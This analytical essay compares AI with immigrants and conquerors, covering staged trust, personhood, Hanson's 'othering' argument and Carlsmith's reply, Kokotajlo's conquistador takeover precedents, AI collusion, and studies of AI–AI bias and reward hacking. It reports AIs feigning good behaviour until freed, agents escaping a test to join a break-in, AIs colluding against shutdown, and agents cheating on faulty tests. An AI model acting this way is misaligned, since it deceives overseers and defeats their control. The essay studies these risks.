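*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as disempowered only when they have permanently lost any realistic means to change the arrangements. People delegate decisions to pilots, surgeons and central banks without being disempowered, because they can change the rules or appoint somebody else. By this standard, how much a government gives up by letting AI run its tax office depends on whether it could still run the office another way.

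### Strict admission for machines

People with opposite views on human immigration have drawn similar conclusions about AI from the immigration comparison. James Hughes has argued for decades that citizenship should be open to any being with the right mental capacities. He wants open borders for people but what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines.

Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, applies to superintelligent machines an argument that the bioethicist Nick Agar made in 2010 against radical human enhancement, naming Hughes among his opponents. Agar thought that radically enhanced humans would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. He also thought that ordinary people would lose their autonomy even if the enhanced meant well, because they would be living under a power they couldn't understand. Hughes still thinks Agar was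 wrong about enhanced humans, because they would arrive one at a time, and a woman with a brain implant would still vote, pay taxes and be somebody's daughter. But he thinks the argument is right about superintelligent machines, which are made by companies seeking profit and which even their creators don't understand.

Hughes argues that the democratic state, not companies, should decide whether and how AIs with wills of their own come into existence. If machines with genuine interests do arrive, the state should examine their values and behaviour and extend their legal status as they earn trust. They could eventually gain personhood, but should never have it from the start. Hughes admits that this is an ironic position for a supporter of open immigration. He treats human migrants differently because everyone knows the needs, fears and capacity for loyalty of human beings, while nobody yet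 knows those of machine minds.

This distinction is reasonable and doesn't depend on disliking anything foreign, but it is hard to apply in practice. Extending trust in stages works only if good behaviour during the trial predicts good behaviour afterwards, and an AI that wanted more freedom would have good reason to behave well until it got it. The same is true of a human on probation, but officials have long experience with humans, and a human who deceives them is only one person. The policy also controls only membership, which AI doesn't need for most of its influence, since a state could deny citizenship to every AI and still let AI write its laws.

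Joe Allen argues from hostility to human immigrants to restrictions on AI. His phrase "algorithmic immigrants" became the label for a campaign on the American right in September 2026. According to Gizmodo, he accused Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI of using data centres to train replacements for American workers, and called this "the greater replacement". The phrase alludes to the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory about elites using immigration to replace white populations. Hughes detests that politics but also writes that dangerous code is the real Great Replacement. Whether Allen's hostility is simply prejudice against a new target is a separate question from whether his policies would work.

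Allen's opponent in the debate was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, who suggested that such talk was partly a "psyop from the left". Judging by the applause, the audience moved towards Allen. The wider public was also receptive, since Gallup has found that more Americans would accept a nuclear power plant in their community than an AI data centre. Data centres are a natural target for anyone who wants a border against AI, because they need land, electricity and permits, all of which a town can refuse. But refusing a data centre does little to keep AI out of a town, because it will still arrive over the internet.

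Allen's better argument is that if people working for a company whispered to a child that he should kill himself, prosecutors would charge them. This supports holding someone responsible for what AI does, but it has nothing to do with immigrants, since it applies equally wherever the AI is built and whoever builds it.

### Legal personhood

Courts already treat many nonhuman things as legal persons. At Davos, Harari gave the examples of corporations, rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India. Humans make the decisions for all of them, as when trustees sue on a god's behalf. An AI could decide for itself to file a lawsuit or buy a company, which would make its legal personhood much less of a fiction.

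Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. Both laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, so a river in Idaho cannot become a legal person as one in New Zealand has. Proposals to recognize AI in law have come mainly from scholars. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests a new legal form called the A-corp, partly to deal with liability. To hold an AI agent responsible, a court has to establish which agent did the harm, and that is difficult when agents can copy themselves.

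Critics of the proposal say that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* replies that AI may take over much of the economy whatever its legal form. It suggests that governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and that this might do less damage than taxing human workers, who sometimes respond by working less. For other kinds of lost influence, it relies on political remedies, because humans will keep the right to vote and to regulate AI. This last reply is weak because the concern behind gradual disempowerment is that governments will pay less attention to voters they don't need, even if those voters keep the vote.

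Refusing to recognize an AI could also wrong it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, who must obey rules she has no say in. She cannot vote, own property or choose to sign a contract, and the company that made her doesn't let her form political opinions in case they annoy customers. Democracies face the same problem with guest workers who live in a country for decades without a path to citizenship. The usual remedy is to let them become citizens, but that would be dangerous with beings that can be copied. If each copy of Emma had a vote, whoever had the most computer chips could run enough copies to win an election.

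One country's refusal to recognise AIs as persons may have little effect if another country recognises them. Harari asks what other countries would do if the United States recognised millions of AIs as persons and they started running corporations. A country could block those corporations, perhaps cutting itself off from the American financial system, or let them in and accept decisions by AIs that it doesn't recognise. Even without any new law, an AI can make all the decisions at a company whose shares belong to a human. The important difference is that the profits then go to the human, who can still sell the company or close it down.

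### What admission would mean for AI

The comparison between admitting immigrants and admitting AI works best for visa conditions. A government can decide which AI systems may treat patients or manage pension funds, just as it decides which jobs a foreign worker may take, and it can withdraw permission. It can also refuse a foreign company's AI access to its market. This is fairly close to turning someone away at the border, except that anyone who has already downloaded the model keeps a copy.

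The border analogy works badly for AI that companies build domestically. Such a system never crosses a border where an official could examine it, and it may be doing useful work inside the company long before the public hears of it. It may also escape before anyone has decided to admit it. Allen's example was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined that attack from a test in which they were supposed to be isolated. The first border in that case was the edge of a company's test environment, which the company was responsible for guarding.

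Switching an AI off is the nearest equivalent to deporting an immigrant. It is easy when nobody depends on the AI, but a hospital that has dismissed its human schedulers cannot easily do without the AI that replaced them. If the AI had interests of its own, switching it off permanently would also be much harsher than deportation, because a deported person goes on living elsewhere and a domestically built AI has no other country to be sent back to.

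Human migrants usually apply for themselves and bear the consequences if they break the rules. With AI, a company makes the system, wants it admitted and expects to profit from it. The company is more like an employer sponsoring foreign workers, so a government that takes the comparison seriously should direct most of its questions, and its penalties, at the company.

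## Is fear of AI a form of prejudice?

When people who already dislike immigrants call AI an immigrant, it is natural to suspect that they have just found another group to dislike. The economist Robin Hanson, who researched AI from 1984 to 1993, extends this suspicion to most people who think AI might destroy humanity, including those who are happy to live among foreigners. He accuses them of "othering" AI, or treating it as alien and threatening because it is different, without evidence about how it behaves.

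Hanson himself has drawn the parallel with immigration. The forum post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his remark that people have often voiced similar concerns about admitting too many foreigners and about letting the young question inherited traditions. His argument depends more on the comparison with the young, because he thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants.

### Hanson's argument

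In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith sets out the argument that fear of AI is prejudice in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to want things that would make the future worthless. Second, AIs would be no worse than future humans in either respect. Third, the extra fear is therefore arbitrary partiality towards one's own kind.

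Hanson spends most of his effort on the middle step. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that companies will build AIs to fill roles designed for people, so the AIs will think and act roughly as people do. Like a human employee, an AI might still behave strangely in an unusual situation, or deceive its owners when it could get away with it. Companies test and monitor their employees to deal with this, and Hanson expects them to do the same with AI, since they and their customers suffer most of the harm from mistakes.

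Hanson also thinks people misunderstand why humans are mostly peaceful. Working adults could in principle kill everyone who has retired and take their savings. He thinks fear of punishment and disapproval stops them more than kindness does. Anyone who joined such a plot would also have to worry about being the target of the next one. AIs living under the same laws would have similar reasons to behave.

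In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson points out that human values have changed enormously over history, and he doubts that reasoning had much to do with it. He expects them to change faster in future, even without AI. Each generation also takes over wealth and power from the one before, and a later one might do so violently. He asks why anyone should worry more about AIs doing these things than about their own great-grandchildren.

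Hanson based his diagnosis partly on recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, including Grace. He found that those who were most worried tended to think that AIs would be more selfish, more deceptive and better at plotting together, and also that AIs' experiences mattered less. He compares this to the way people who favour natives over foreigners tend to think badly of foreigners' abilities and motives. He argues that partiality explains these correlations, which would otherwise be puzzling.

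These correlations are easy to explain, though. Someone who believes that companies have little control over the goals a trained AI ends up with will for that reason expect AIs to be alien, deceptive and dangerous, without disliking them. Hanson himself grants that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it, so the correlations can't show which came first.

### AIs as descendants

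Hanson's most unusual claim is that people who fear AI are misapplying an evolved instinct. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, also from 2023, he writes that evolution made humans wary of strange and powerful rivals living alongside them, but indulgent towards their own descendants. He counts AIs as descendants because culture now shapes human behaviour more than DNA does, and AIs inherit that culture. He compares fear of AI to wanting to ban space travel in case people in space one day outnumber those on Earth and kill them. Before anyone has left, Hanson says, there are no rivals in space, only grandchildren who might live there.

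He insists that he means "descendant" literally. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defines a descendant as any later thing that inherits a tendency to produce more things like itself, so even a novel can be a descendant of its author. A reader objected that people care about their biological children because of instinct and tradition, and that applying the word to AI doesn't make people care about AI in the same way. That seems right. People don't have to want what natural selection favours, and many choose not to have children.

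Hanson also says that the descendants most worth indulging include those who do the least harm to other descendants. Human children are descendants too, so if AIs were likely to kill them, AIs would rank low by this standard. Hanson therefore still has to show that AIs would not be especially dangerous.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, attacks the argument for fearing AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that the process that shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but few would have predicted from this that they would invent contraception. Likewise, nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill everyone, and most of the things they could want would lead them to do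 so. Hanson replies that this proves too much. Culture also shapes future humans in unpredictable ways, and they will also be more powerful than people today, so by the same reasoning we should expect them to kill anyone weaker.

Some of the people Hanson spoke to answered that AI could change much faster. He isn't sure why speed should be measured by the clock rather than by the events the creatures involved live through. But clock time matters a great deal to people alive now, because most of them would live to see beings with alien values take over in ten years, and none would if it took five hundred. Human descendants also start from the same body and brain in every generation, and they depend on adults for years before they have any power. Hanson thinks culture makes humans nearly as pliable as AIs, but no culture has yet removed basic biological needs such as food.

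A commenter on the essay quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Breeders made dogs friendly by refusing to breed from aggressive ones, and AI companies similarly decide which systems to develop and release. The comparison supports Hanson because dog breeding shows that selection can produce a reliably friendly creature. But a breeder can see when a dog bites, and dogs don't know to hide their aggression from the breeder, as an AI might.

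### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agrees that fear of AI is fear of something different and hard to control, but he denies that all such fear is othering in Hanson's sense. His example is Bob, who differs from other people because he likes to murder. It is reasonable to fear Bob and to keep him away from power. Carlsmith accepts that people have often mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones, and he thinks everyone should be very wary of repeating this, but he argues that liberal tolerance has always had limits.

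He also rejects the charge that people who fear AI don't care about it. Yudkowsky and others like him are generally willing to care about an AI that can feel, and they don't object to minds made of silicon. They are therefore not guilty of the simplest kind of speciesism, giving less weight to a being's interests because of its species. People can care about a being's welfare and still worry about how it will behave. A prison reformer can campaign for better food and medical care for violent prisoners without wanting them released.

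Hanson and Carlsmith therefore disagree about whether AIs would be more dangerous than future humans, not about whether prejudice or murder is bad. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the fact that companies will train AIs for human jobs to the conclusion that AIs will have humanlike values. An accountant who cares only about her salary can do her job as well as one who loves the firm, and the difference may appear only when she has a chance to empty the firm's bank account. Carlsmith also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the military and physical power, since humans could no longer enforce them.

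Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about future humans more seriously. If human values really would drift until people's descendants created a world that people today would find worthless even on reflection, he thinks that would be a reason to worry about future humans too, rather than to relax about AI. Hanson suggests that people should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't impose their values on the future. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost any being, even one that loved suffering, would be glad that nobody had stopped it from ending up with the values it has.

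It makes more sense to ask whether the Greeks would approve. If someone explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might agree and be glad that later generations abolished it. But Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason drove the change. Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with trying to control what later generations value, and he thinks people who want to control AIs' values should share some of that discomfort. This part of Hanson's criticism applies even if AIs are dangerous.

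Some evidence would bear on the disputed claim, such as how AIs behave when they think nobody is watching, whether they go on behaving well after they gain real power, and how they compare with human employees given the same opportunities. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against Hanson's confidence in testing, because the AI agents involved were taking part in a test at the time, and the victim was a company that hadn't built them. Hanson allowed for harm to outsiders and suggested stricter liability for it. The most important evidence would be how AIs behave once humans can no longer stop them, but nobody can safely observe that in advance. People have to judge it from weaker evidence, and disagreeing with Hanson about it is not by itself a sign of prejudice.

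### Realistic and symbolic threats

Psychologists have studied fear of other groups for decades, mostly in the context of ethnic conflict and immigration. They call the group a person identifies with the in-group, and any other group an out-group. *A latent profile analysis of Germans’ threat perceptions*, a study of attitudes to refugees, describes how older theories each focused on one source of hostility, such as competition for resources. Integrated threat theory combines several sources. As *Understanding intergroup violence justification* explains, a realistic threat is a threat to the in-group's material interests, including its jobs, public services and safety. A symbolic threat is a threat to its values, norms and identity.

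Harari's list of complaints about AI immigrants includes both kinds of threat. An AI that takes someone's job is a realistic threat, and an AI that changes religion or romance is a symbolic one. The word "realistic" is slightly misleading, because it describes what people fear losing, not whether they are likely to lose it. The theory is about perceived threats. A factory worker could be right that newcomers will compete for his job and wrong that they despise his religion, and both beliefs might make him hostile.

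Studies disagree about whether realistic or symbolic threat matters more, partly because the two usually occur together in real life. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) separated them in a simulation where AI agents played members of rival groups. Symbolic threat led to hostility when there was little material danger, but it became secondary once the agents perceived a realistic threat. This is at best weak evidence about humans, since the agents were language models imitating people.

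*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants in total. Participants read about an AI described as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Autonomy increased the perceived threat from AI more than sentience, which had no consistent effect on it. Sentience did more to increase moral consideration, meaning how far people thought AIs deserved fair and caring treatment.

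The participants were more alarmed by AI described as autonomous than by AI described as having feelings. Autonomy does bear on danger, since an autonomous system can do harm that nobody told it to do. If people simply recoiled from artificial minds, as Hanson suggests some do, an AI with feelings should have alarmed them at least as much. Describing the AI as autonomous increased both moral consideration and perceived threat, which fits Carlsmith's view that the two are compatible. But the participants were reacting to short descriptions, and a person might feel differently about an AI that had just taken over her department.

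### Whether fear of machines spreads to foreigners

Hanson thinks people generalise from particular conflicts and come to favour their own side more strongly the more different the other side feels. If so, one might expect the same people to fear both AI and foreigners, but a survey Hanson cites gives little sign of this. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about AI, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned that it might end the human race. The level of concern did not differ meaningfully between the political parties, although immigration divides them sharply.

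Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) proposed in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* that robots might even bring humans together. Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but compared with a robot they have a lot in common, including being made of flesh and blood. The researchers tested this in six studies with 3,312 participants. In most of the studies, the out-groups were immigrants and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation.

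| Study | Participants | How robots came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Participants rated how anxious robots made them | More anxiety about robots went with slightly less anxiety about human out-groups (correlation −0.18) |
| 2 | 323 | Participants read that robots were taking jobs, or that robots were a fad | Those who read about robots taking jobs rejected 0.38 of four out-groups as neighbours on average, against 0.59 for the others |
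| 3 | 599 | Half also rated a humanoid robot for roles such as doctor or child's spouse | That half rated human out-groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| 4 | 729 | Participants shared out imaginary bonuses in a community with or without robot workers | The gap between White and Black workers was $4.67 without robots and $1.29 with them |
| 5 | 583 | Participants wrote about robot workers, an anxious moment or their breakfast | No overall difference in prejudice |
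| 6 | 607 | Half read that robots might soon marry people and run for office | That half rated human out-groups 5.2 points higher |

The average effect across all six studies was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some individual results are also weaker than they look. The second study had no neutral comparison group, and its differences only just reached statistical significance. In the third, people who had just considered a robot as a son-in-law may have rated a human immigrant more highly by contrast, without liking immigrants any better. The bonus experiment is harder to explain this way, but the money wasn't real, and even without robots the gap was under 5% of the average bonus.

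Other evidence suggests the opposite. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), reported 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of them used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was bad for workers tended to have more negative attitudes towards immigrants. This held after the researchers allowed for political ideology and for other worries about jobs, such as companies moving work overseas. Further studies linked worry about automation to support for stricter immigration policies, and suggested that both realistic and symbolic threat help explain the link.

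The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes the last of the 12, an experiment on layoffs. Participants imagined a company that needed to cut costs, either by restructuring its departments or by adopting technology to do people's work. They then chose what percentage of each kind of worker to dismiss. Those who read about the new technology chose to dismiss a larger share of the immigrants.

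Jackson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people can think of automation in two ways. A humanoid robot with a job looks like a member of another group, which makes all humans seem alike by comparison. A self-checkout counter is just a machine, so the people who lose work to it may see other humans as their competitors. This could explain the result of the layoff experiment, which presented automation as new technology a company adopts to cut costs. Automation in real economies seems to affect people more like the checkout than the robot. Among 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also saw larger increases in open prejudice, and rising unemployment explained part of this.

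Superhuman AI could have either effect. A chatbot with a name and a voice might seem like a member of another group, but an office worker may lose her job to software she never talks to. Telling her that software replaced her might not change her mind about immigrants. *Automation, immigration and fear* (Axios, 2019) describes three studies in which Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at MIT, told people about the jobs that automation might eliminate. This information did not change their opposition to immigration and trade.

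People united by a threat from machines might still not treat one another as equals. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* covers three experiments, the first with 270 participants. In these, people who perceived robots as a threat leaned towards more unequal and hierarchical social arrangements, though less so when they believed that their society could manage robots well.

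### Why a fear's origin does not settle whether it is true

Even if Hanson is right that people fear AI mainly because it is strange, AI could still be dangerous. Villagers might accuse an upstream tannery of poisoning their river because they despise the owner's religion, but the river might still be poisoned, and someone would have to test the water to find out.

The villagers' prejudice does weaken their accusation as evidence. If they would have accused the owner whatever was in the river, their accusation is no evidence about the river. In the same way, if people would fear any powerful stranger, the 46% of Americans who worry about extinction are not much evidence that extinction is likely. This doesn't affect the arguments about how companies train AIs and what AIs do in tests, because those arguments don't depend on how many people fear AI. Similarly, Hanson thinks being on the autistic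 spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual ways of thinking, but adds that this doesn't obviously make him wrong.

A real danger from AI would not justify hostility to migrants either. Grace worries about AI's unknown values and sheer numbers, which a family moving from Mexico to Texas doesn't share. The long record of how immigrants' children do would not change even if AI were as dangerous as Yudkowsky believes. In the layoff experiment, participants chose to dismiss more of the immigrants even though they had nothing to do with the company's decision to automate.

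## Conquest, and whether AIs would act as one group

Fear of powerful strangers can be reasonable, because small groups of outsiders have sometimes taken over countries much larger than their own. These conquests resemble what people fear from AI more closely than ordinary immigration does. They depended heavily on who sided with whom, and nobody knows whom AIs would side with.

### Vortigern's mercenaries

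After his talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Harari told the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons whose people were losing to the Picts and Scots from the north. In Harari's version, Vortigern brings over Anglo-Saxons from Germany and Scandinavia to fight for him. They win, notice that the country is rich and its people weak and disunited, and take it for themselves. Harari argued that everyone knows a mercenary has a mind of his own and may rebel, but leaders who want AI to fight their wars don't consider that the same may be true of AI.

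The written evidence for the story is poor. The monk Gildas, writing in the sixth century, described a "proud tyrant" who invited Saxons to fight off northern raiders. In Gildas's account, the Saxons complained about their rations, broke the agreement and ravaged the country. But he was preaching against the sins of British rulers, and he gave few names or dates. Bede, who named Vortigern, wrote almost three centuries after the supposed events.

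Ancient DNA, however, shows a migration that a band of mercenaries could not have produced by seizing power. Gretzinger, Sayer and colleagues (2022), in *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool*, analysed the remains of 460 people, 278 of them from England. In Iron Age England, about 1% of people's ancestry came from continental northern Europe. In early medieval England the average was 76%, though it was much lower in the south and southwest. The migrants included women as well as men, and they kept arriving from the late Roman period into the eleventh century.

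The newcomers didn't simply replace the locals either. One family in a cemetery at Dover had only continental ancestry for at least three generations, until a woman of local ancestry joined it and had two daughters. Men of local ancestry were as likely to be buried with weapons as men of immigrant ancestry. Women of immigrant ancestry had grave goods more often than local women, which may mean that local women ranked lower. DNA cannot show who ruled or whether anyone broke a treaty, so there may have been a coup at some point in these centuries. But most of the change came from families arriving in large numbers, which is closer to the immigration nightmare that Grace described than to Harari's story.

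A better documented example of the danger Harari describes comes from Egypt, where a sultan bought boys as slaves and had them trained as soldiers, known as Mamluks. They served him well, but in 1250, soon after his death, they killed his son and took power. This case resembles AI more closely than hiring foreign mercenaries does, because the sultan had shaped his soldiers' loyalties from childhood. Their training seems to have made them loyal to him but not to his heir.

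The Mamluks were able to take over because the state depended on them for its defence and because they lived and trained together, which made it easy for them to act together. A government that handed its defence to AI would depend on it in the same way, but it is much less certain that the AIs would act together.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He based this on three conquests that began within about 25 years of one another. The table gives his figures.

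| Conqueror | European soldiers | Local help | Disease and civil war | What he won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first; about 1,000 in the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Smallpox arrived during the war | The Aztec capital, then the region |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | Some Inca generals, and emperors who ruled as Spanish puppets | Both, before he arrived | The Inca empire, after decades of rebellions |
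| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Allies he found in local conflicts | Neither played a part | Strategic ports |

Kokotajlo gives Cortés about 500 men and 13 horses, while Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives him 600 men and 16 horses. With either force, he was invading an empire of several million people.

European weapons helped. The Aztecs and Incas had never seen steel armour, horses or guns. But armoured men could still be killed, gunpowder ran short, and some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

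He thinks the missing factor was the conquerors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century sailing around Africa and seizing ports. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and gave orders through him. The Incas let Pizarro approach their emperor because Pizarro promised to come in peace and they didn't expect such a small force to attempt a kidnapping.

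The conquerors managed this while fighting one another. Cortés had sailed without permission, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards in the middle of his conquest, and Afonso's rivals at home eventually had him demoted.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need revolutionary weapons, or the ability to persuade anyone of anything, to take control. It could begin as the adviser to one human faction, help that faction defeat the others, and end up as the real ruler. *Precedents for the unprecedented* goes further, arguing that if modest advantages in information and coordination were enough for Cortés, a superintelligence with a far larger advantage in foresight could start from a position as weak as his.

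### Disease and local divisions

Disease is the main rival explanation. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the fall of Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, as much to smallpox as to weapons and strategy. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew the concession after reading three histories, and in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* he said his overall opinion had not changed.

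In a discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo points out that smallpox arrived only after the emperor was dead and Cortés had fled the city. It struck Cortés's native allies as well as his enemies, and he still had to fight a huge army to get back in. But many of the Spaniards were immune, and smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, the Aztec ruler who had driven them out. In Peru, disease may have killed the emperor whose death set off the civil war. So disease probably caused some of the division that the conquerors exploited.

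Disease also helps explain why the Spanish kept what they had won. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés's allies outnumbered his Spaniards by at least 80 to 1. They could presumably have turned on him afterwards if their own population had not been collapsing. Kokotajlo himself suggests smallpox may have mattered most at this stage.

He relies on Afonso to show that disease wasn't necessary. But Afonso took ports, which he could supply and defend with better ships, and never tried to rule the large populations inland. So while Afonso's success is good evidence that a small force can control trade routes, it only weakly supports the claim that one can control a continent.

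Local divisions seem to me—

and Kokotajlo's own figures point the same way—to matter more than disease. Europeans made up about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlán, at most. The people of Tlaxcala, a city that sheltered Cortés after his defeat, were fighting the Aztecs, whose power they resented, and the Spaniards were useful allies. They had no reason to think of themselves as one people with the Aztecs, facing Europeans together. A small force can evidently take over a large country if it gains a large local army and arrives when the country is in turmoil. An AI might find similar conditions, since human factions would want its help against each other and its own arrival would be disruptive.

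In all these cases the two sides had equal minds and differed only in tools and organisation, so the weaker side could learn. Manco Inca, who began as a puppet ruler for the Spanish, led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Mapuche of southern Chile took up horses and stayed largely independent until the 1880s. Japan had to open its ports to American warships in the 1850s, but it adopted Western technology and defeated Russia in 1905. Humans could not catch up with AI in this way if the gap in capability were a difference in kind.

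Conquered peoples fared very differently from one another. Some Britons married into immigrant families. Tlaxcala kept some self-government, even though the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies. In the Andes, the Spanish forced people to work in the silver mines at Potosí, where many died. Once they lost power, all these peoples depended on what their conquerors wanted, which varied from case to case.

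### Would AIs take each other's side?

Comparisons with conquest or ethnic conflict usually treat "the AIs" as one party and "the humans" as another. Among humans, it takes very little to create such a division. Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel asked schoolboys in Bristol to estimate the number of dots on a screen, then told them they were grouped as overestimators or underestimators. In another version he told them they were grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. He actually assigned them at random. The boys didn't know who else was in their group and had no history of conflict with the other group.

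Each boy then divided points, worth small amounts of money, between other boys whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not give himself any. One set of options ranged from 7 points for a member of his own group and 1 for a member of the other, to 19 and 25 respectively. Fairness influenced the choices, but the boys tended to favour their own group, and they often accepted fewer points for it in order to keep it ahead. Later experiments suggest that much of this favouritism comes from people expecting members of their own group to return the favour.

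Language models have picked up some of this habit from human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, favoured the in-group and disparaged out-groups, and so did some models with further training. But a model that continues "We are" as a human writer would is describing a human group, so the result doesn't show that the model treats other AIs as its in-group.

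An objection in the spirit of Hanson's work is that AIs might not act as one group. Clever people could perhaps overpower everyone else if they joined forces, but they have never formed such a coalition. A clever lawyer has more in common with her family, her firm and her country than with a clever stranger. If the same is true of AIs, conflicts would be between other groups, such as rival companies or countries, with humans and AIs on both sides.

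A commenter in the discussion of *Why not wait on AI risk* replies that AIs with different goals could still gang up on humans, because all of them would want something systematically different from what humans want. European colonisers ganged up on native peoples even while fighting each other, and humans did the same to horses. Horses are a poor example because they didn't build humans or put each one to work for a particular horse, whereas AIs start out inside human institutions, working for particular people. The colonial example gives only mixed support, since Cortés fought other Spaniards and defeated the Aztecs with a mostly native army.

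Still, the comparison with clever people leaves out a motive that AIs may share. Humans can switch off or retrain any of them, whatever its goals, and an AI with goals of its own might want to prevent that. Prisoners are a closer comparison, because strangers who agree on nothing else may all want to get out. Prison governors deal with this partly by recruiting informers. *Why do they collude with each other* includes the same idea, that a single AI faction siding with humans could report all the others. The reply is that this becomes unreliable once AIs are far smarter than humans, because people might no longer be able to judge the arguments they are given.

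AIs would also have to trust each other. Some people expect them to do this by reading each other's code, but *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares that to humans making agreements by looking at each other's brain scans. An AI could run a copy of another AI to see what it would do, but the copy might notice that it was being tested, as it might when humans run the test. Similar training doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since humans are very similar to each other and still go to war.

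Copies of one model are a special case. They have no reason to compete if they all aim for the same change in the world, since it doesn't matter which copy brings it about. But if each copy's goal is a high score for its own work, they are rivals, like salespeople competing for a single bonus.

### Imitation, coordination and loyalty

Evidence that AIs influence or prefer one another can point to imitation, coordination or loyalty. An AI imitates another when it copies what the other did because that seems to work or to be allowed. AIs coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another so that each gets something it wants. A loyal AI would give something up for other AIs even when it would gain more by siding with humans.

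An AI's preference for AI-written text might look like loyalty. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed five language models pairs of texts about the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. They showed each pair in both orders and asked the models which item they would recommend. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models chose it for 89% of products, 78% of papers and 70% of films. Human judges, who didn't know which text was AI-written, chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time.

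There were only 13 human judges, and the models are old by 2026 standards. More importantly, nobody told the models who had written the texts. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) raised the possibility that the models were responding to something other than AI authorship. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answered a different worry, that the human texts were amateurish, by noting that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts.

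*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the 21,828 valid choices to see whether models favoured their own work. A model that did so would like its own text more than the text's general appeal and the model's general liking for machine prose would predict. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which chance could explain, and the analysis would very probably have detected an advantage of five points. In 4 of 15 cases, the model that liked a text most had written it, compared with the 3 expected by chance with five models.

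Żatuchin's result doesn't rule out a preference for AIs in general, but a shared taste in prose is a simpler explanation. That taste could do harm even if AIs had no loyalty to each other. If AI assistants did most of the shopping, a person who wrote her own advertisements would lose sales, and Laurito and colleagues worry that people would have to pay for AI writing help to compete.

Cheating spreads between AIs much more strongly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents who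 saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The record showed agents how to cheat, and the "accepted" label suggested that they were allowed to. Both seem to have mattered. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96%, but only to 68%. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

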